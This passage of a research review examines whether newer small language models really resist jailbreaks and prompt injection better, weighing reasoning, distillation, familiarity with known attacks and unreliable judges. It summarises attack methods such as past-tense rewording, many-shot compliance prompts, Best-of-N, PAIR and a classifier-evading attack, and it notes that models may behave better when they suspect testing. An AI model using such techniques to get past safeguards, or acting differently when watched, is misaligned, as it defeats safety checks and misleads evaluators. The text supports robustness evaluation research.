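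*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning alone by varying how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while keeping each model's size and training the same. On StrongReject, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. OpenAI used the same kind of score in the comparison where o3-mini beat GPT-4o, so some of o3-mini's lead probably came from reasoning.

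People also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more. Forty red teamers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were nearly equal, at 15.6 to 16.8. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks. When the team reused attacks from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

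This protection may be less reliable in small models. Zaremba and colleagues also tried a prompt that pushes a model to reason less, combined with many examples of a model giving in to the attacker. The smaller o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut off the reasoning at a set number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. When QwQ-32B's limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%. But more reasoning made no clear difference to how the models handled harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

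Other researchers found that reasoning made models easier to attack. In *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded more often against almost every open model when reasoning was on. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports the same for prompt injection against Alibaba's Qwen-Flash in nearly all scenarios. It suggests that reasoning helped the model carry out the attacker's complex goals.

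These results may differ because reasoning helps only when the model has a clear rule to apply. OpenAI had taught its models the safety rules, and Wu and colleagues told the models in their injection prompts not to follow instructions in the data. Zaremba and colleagues say that extra reasoning helps a model apply its rules but doesn't give it those rules. Without a rule, more reasoning may instead help the model work out what the attacker wants.

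Reasoning therefore probably gives OpenAI's newer small models an advantage over GPT-4o, but it could put a newer model from another developer at a disadvantage. It can't explain why GPT-4o mini resists prompt injection better than GPT-4o, because neither GPT-4o mini nor GPT-4o reasons before answering. Reasoning is also only partly an alternative explanation to safety training, since OpenAI's safety training relies on reasoning.

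### Distillation from a larger model

Developers can make a small model more capable by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger "teacher" model. If the small model also learns to refuse what the teacher refuses, some of its robustness comes from the teacher's size. Comparing the new small model with an old large one would then make size look less important than it is.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether distillation explains any commercial small model's robustness. None of the OpenAI and Anthropic results above compares a small model trained on a larger one's outputs with the same model trained without them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on open models, where distillation often weakened refusals.

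*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three student models on replies from a teacher, o1-mini, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks succeeded 3.1% of the time against o1-mini. The students' rates rose after training, from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B's rise from 12.5% to 13.9% was not statistically significant.

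One likely cause is that o1-mini often gave a careful partial answer instead of refusing outright. An automated judge classified a third of its replies as borderline in this way. When the researchers removed these replies from the training data, the attack success rate fell below its original level in two of the student models. The students had apparently learned to engage with harmful requests but not to limit their answers as o1-mini did.

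*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, and did the same with similar pairs from the Gemma and Qwen families, using only harmless training examples. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8% when the examples had the usual chat formatting, and to 29.8% when they were plain text.

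Distillation may not be what weakened the students' refusals, though. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on the same examples without a teacher. With chat formatting, Qwen's compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 17.7% to 31.9% without a teacher and to 30.8% with one, so further training of either kind weakened its refusals. Llama's refusals weakened more with a teacher (39.8% compliance) than without one (22.5%).

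All the student models in both experiments already had safety training, which the new training could damage. A developer might instead distil into a model that doesn't yet refuse anything, use far more data and add safety training afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which students inherited a teacher's robustness. So distillation doesn't automatically pass refusals to a smaller model, but a developer may still be able to transfer them.

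### Attacks that newer models already know

Developers can train new models on published jailbreaks, and may do so by accident if the training data include the prompts or articles explaining why they work. An older model could not have been trained on attacks published later. A test that uses a fixed list of public attacks therefore favours the newer model, whatever its size, even if both models are equally weak against attacks that were in neither model's training data.

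Huang and colleagues found that newer models had lower attack success rates, but they sent the same attack prompts to all 12 target models. Where a method needed a model to work on, they built the prompts with Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o mini. An attacker who had worked directly on the newer models might have found better prompts.

Zaremba and colleagues ran fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. More reasoning improved robustness to StrongReject's fixed set of 35 jailbreaks, but it made little difference against an attacker model that could revise its prompt up to 25 times. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts.

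Zaremba and colleagues blame the grader for this result. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, for example by turning a question about evading crisis helplines into a general one about online privacy. OpenAI's policy may allow an answer to the new question, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success. The explanation is plausible, and it means the adaptive test didn't measure robustness well, but it doesn't show that the models would have resisted a properly graded adaptive attack.

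Small changes to a known attack can also make it succeed more often. When Zaremba and colleagues filled the prompt with examples of a model complying, the attack worked less than 5% of the time. Rewriting the requests in the past tense raised the rate to as much as 25%, though some of the answers counted as successes may have been acceptable.

Adaptive attacks shrink some newer models' leads but not others. o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o on StrongReject almost disappeared in the live arena. But gpt-oss-20b led GPT-4o by 67 points on the adaptive attack PAIR and by only 15 on fixed templates. The lead on templates was smaller in points because GPT-4o already resisted most of them. In log-odds, the two leads were almost the same (3.89 and 3.95). Familiarity with fixed prompts is therefore unlikely to explain all of gpt-oss-20b's lead, although OpenAI could also have trained it against PAIR.

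Outsiders usually can't check whether a particular jailbreak prompt was in a model's training data, but they can write new prompts that use the same tricks as the public ones and test older and newer models on both sets. If the newer model's lead is much smaller on the new prompts, its familiarity with the public prompts probably explains the difference.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Huang and colleagues designed JailMeter to judge replies more reliably. It splits a reply into short pieces and picks out those that help answer the original harmful question. Two further steps score the selection from 0 to 1 for relevance and for conciseness, and combine the scores as

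relevance − 0.5 × (1 − conciseness)

The system keeps revising the selection until it reaches a set limit or this score stops improving. A final step then decides whether the selected text fully answers the question. A language model carries out each step, so the verdict may depend on which model is used.

The researchers compared judges on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, leaving out replies with obvious refusal phrases. Human labellers counted about 22% of these as successful jailbreaks. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that the labellers agreed with, and recall is the share of the labellers' successes that the judge found. The last column equals 22% multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

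| Judging method | Model used as judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | GPT-4o mini | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench prompt | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| StrongReject | GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o | 76.8% | 86.3% | 25% |
| JailMeter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.7% | 75.3% | 19% |
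| JailMeter | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 6.9% | 2% |

The implied success rate on the same replies ranges from 2% to 92%, depending on how they are judged. Even with the JailMeter method, changing the judging model moves it from 2% to 25%. A more capable judge isn't always better. GPT-4o agreed with the labellers less often than the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and StrongReject's precision and recall both fell to zero with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Huang and colleagues think GPT-5.1 applied StrongReject's already strict criteria even more strictly.

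Scores can therefore change between two system cards because the developer changed the judging model, even if the tested models stayed the same. Within one card, the bigger risk is that the judge makes different errors on each model. Huang and colleagues' comparison can't show how often that happens, because all 330 replies came from one model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers four models, with 6,642 human labels. Automated judges were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' replies. On plain harmful requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% for replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Guessing would score 50% on these balanced samples. The figures are so low partly because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

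A cautious writing style can also mislead a language-model judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply changed such judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. If a newer model tends to open with a refusal and then help anyway, these judges will overestimate its safety.

Repeated attempts produce more false positives, because each extra reply is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows this with Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

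### A comparison that would rule most of these out

A decisive test would compare small and large models from both an older and a newer generation, all made by one developer. Each model would face an adaptive attacker with the same number of attempts and the same amount of compute. The attacker would have to start afresh on each model, because practising on the older models would make the newer ones look more resistant by comparison. Reporting the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show whether the ranking depends on the number of attempts.

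The comparison should also control for reasoning. If the older models have no reasoning mode, the main comparison should use the newer ones with reasoning off, and a second run should show what reasoning adds. Turning reasoning off may not fully suppress it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that open models with a reasoning switch still wrote longer, more reflective answers in direct mode than models trained only to answer directly. Testers should therefore also check the length and style of the replies.

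Models should be compared with deployment classifiers off, because otherwise a better filter could be mistaken for a better model. Turning the classifiers off usually requires the developer's cooperation. The model's own resistance matters in practice because strong attackers can get past the filters. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's biology classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful prompts while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

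Each reply needs one score for whether the model refused and another for how useful the answer was. Putting harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show how much of its ability each model keeps under them. Harmless requests without a jailbreak would show whether a model was refusing more of everything, as Haiku 3.5 did.

People should label a sample of replies from each model to measure the judge's errors separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The formula for a judge's expected rate, turned round, then gives an estimate of the true one:

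true ASR = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose two models both have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies from each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless replies and 10% of the second's, the true ASRs are about 20.5% and 12.5%.

The test would also need about 1,540 independent requests per model to measure the difference between two generation gains to within five points when ASRs are near 50%. Comparing the models request by request could reduce that number.

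This design would still not rule out distillation. To do that, the developer would have to train the new small model again without the larger model's outputs. The models might also behave better because they suspected they were being tested, and none of these controls would prevent that.
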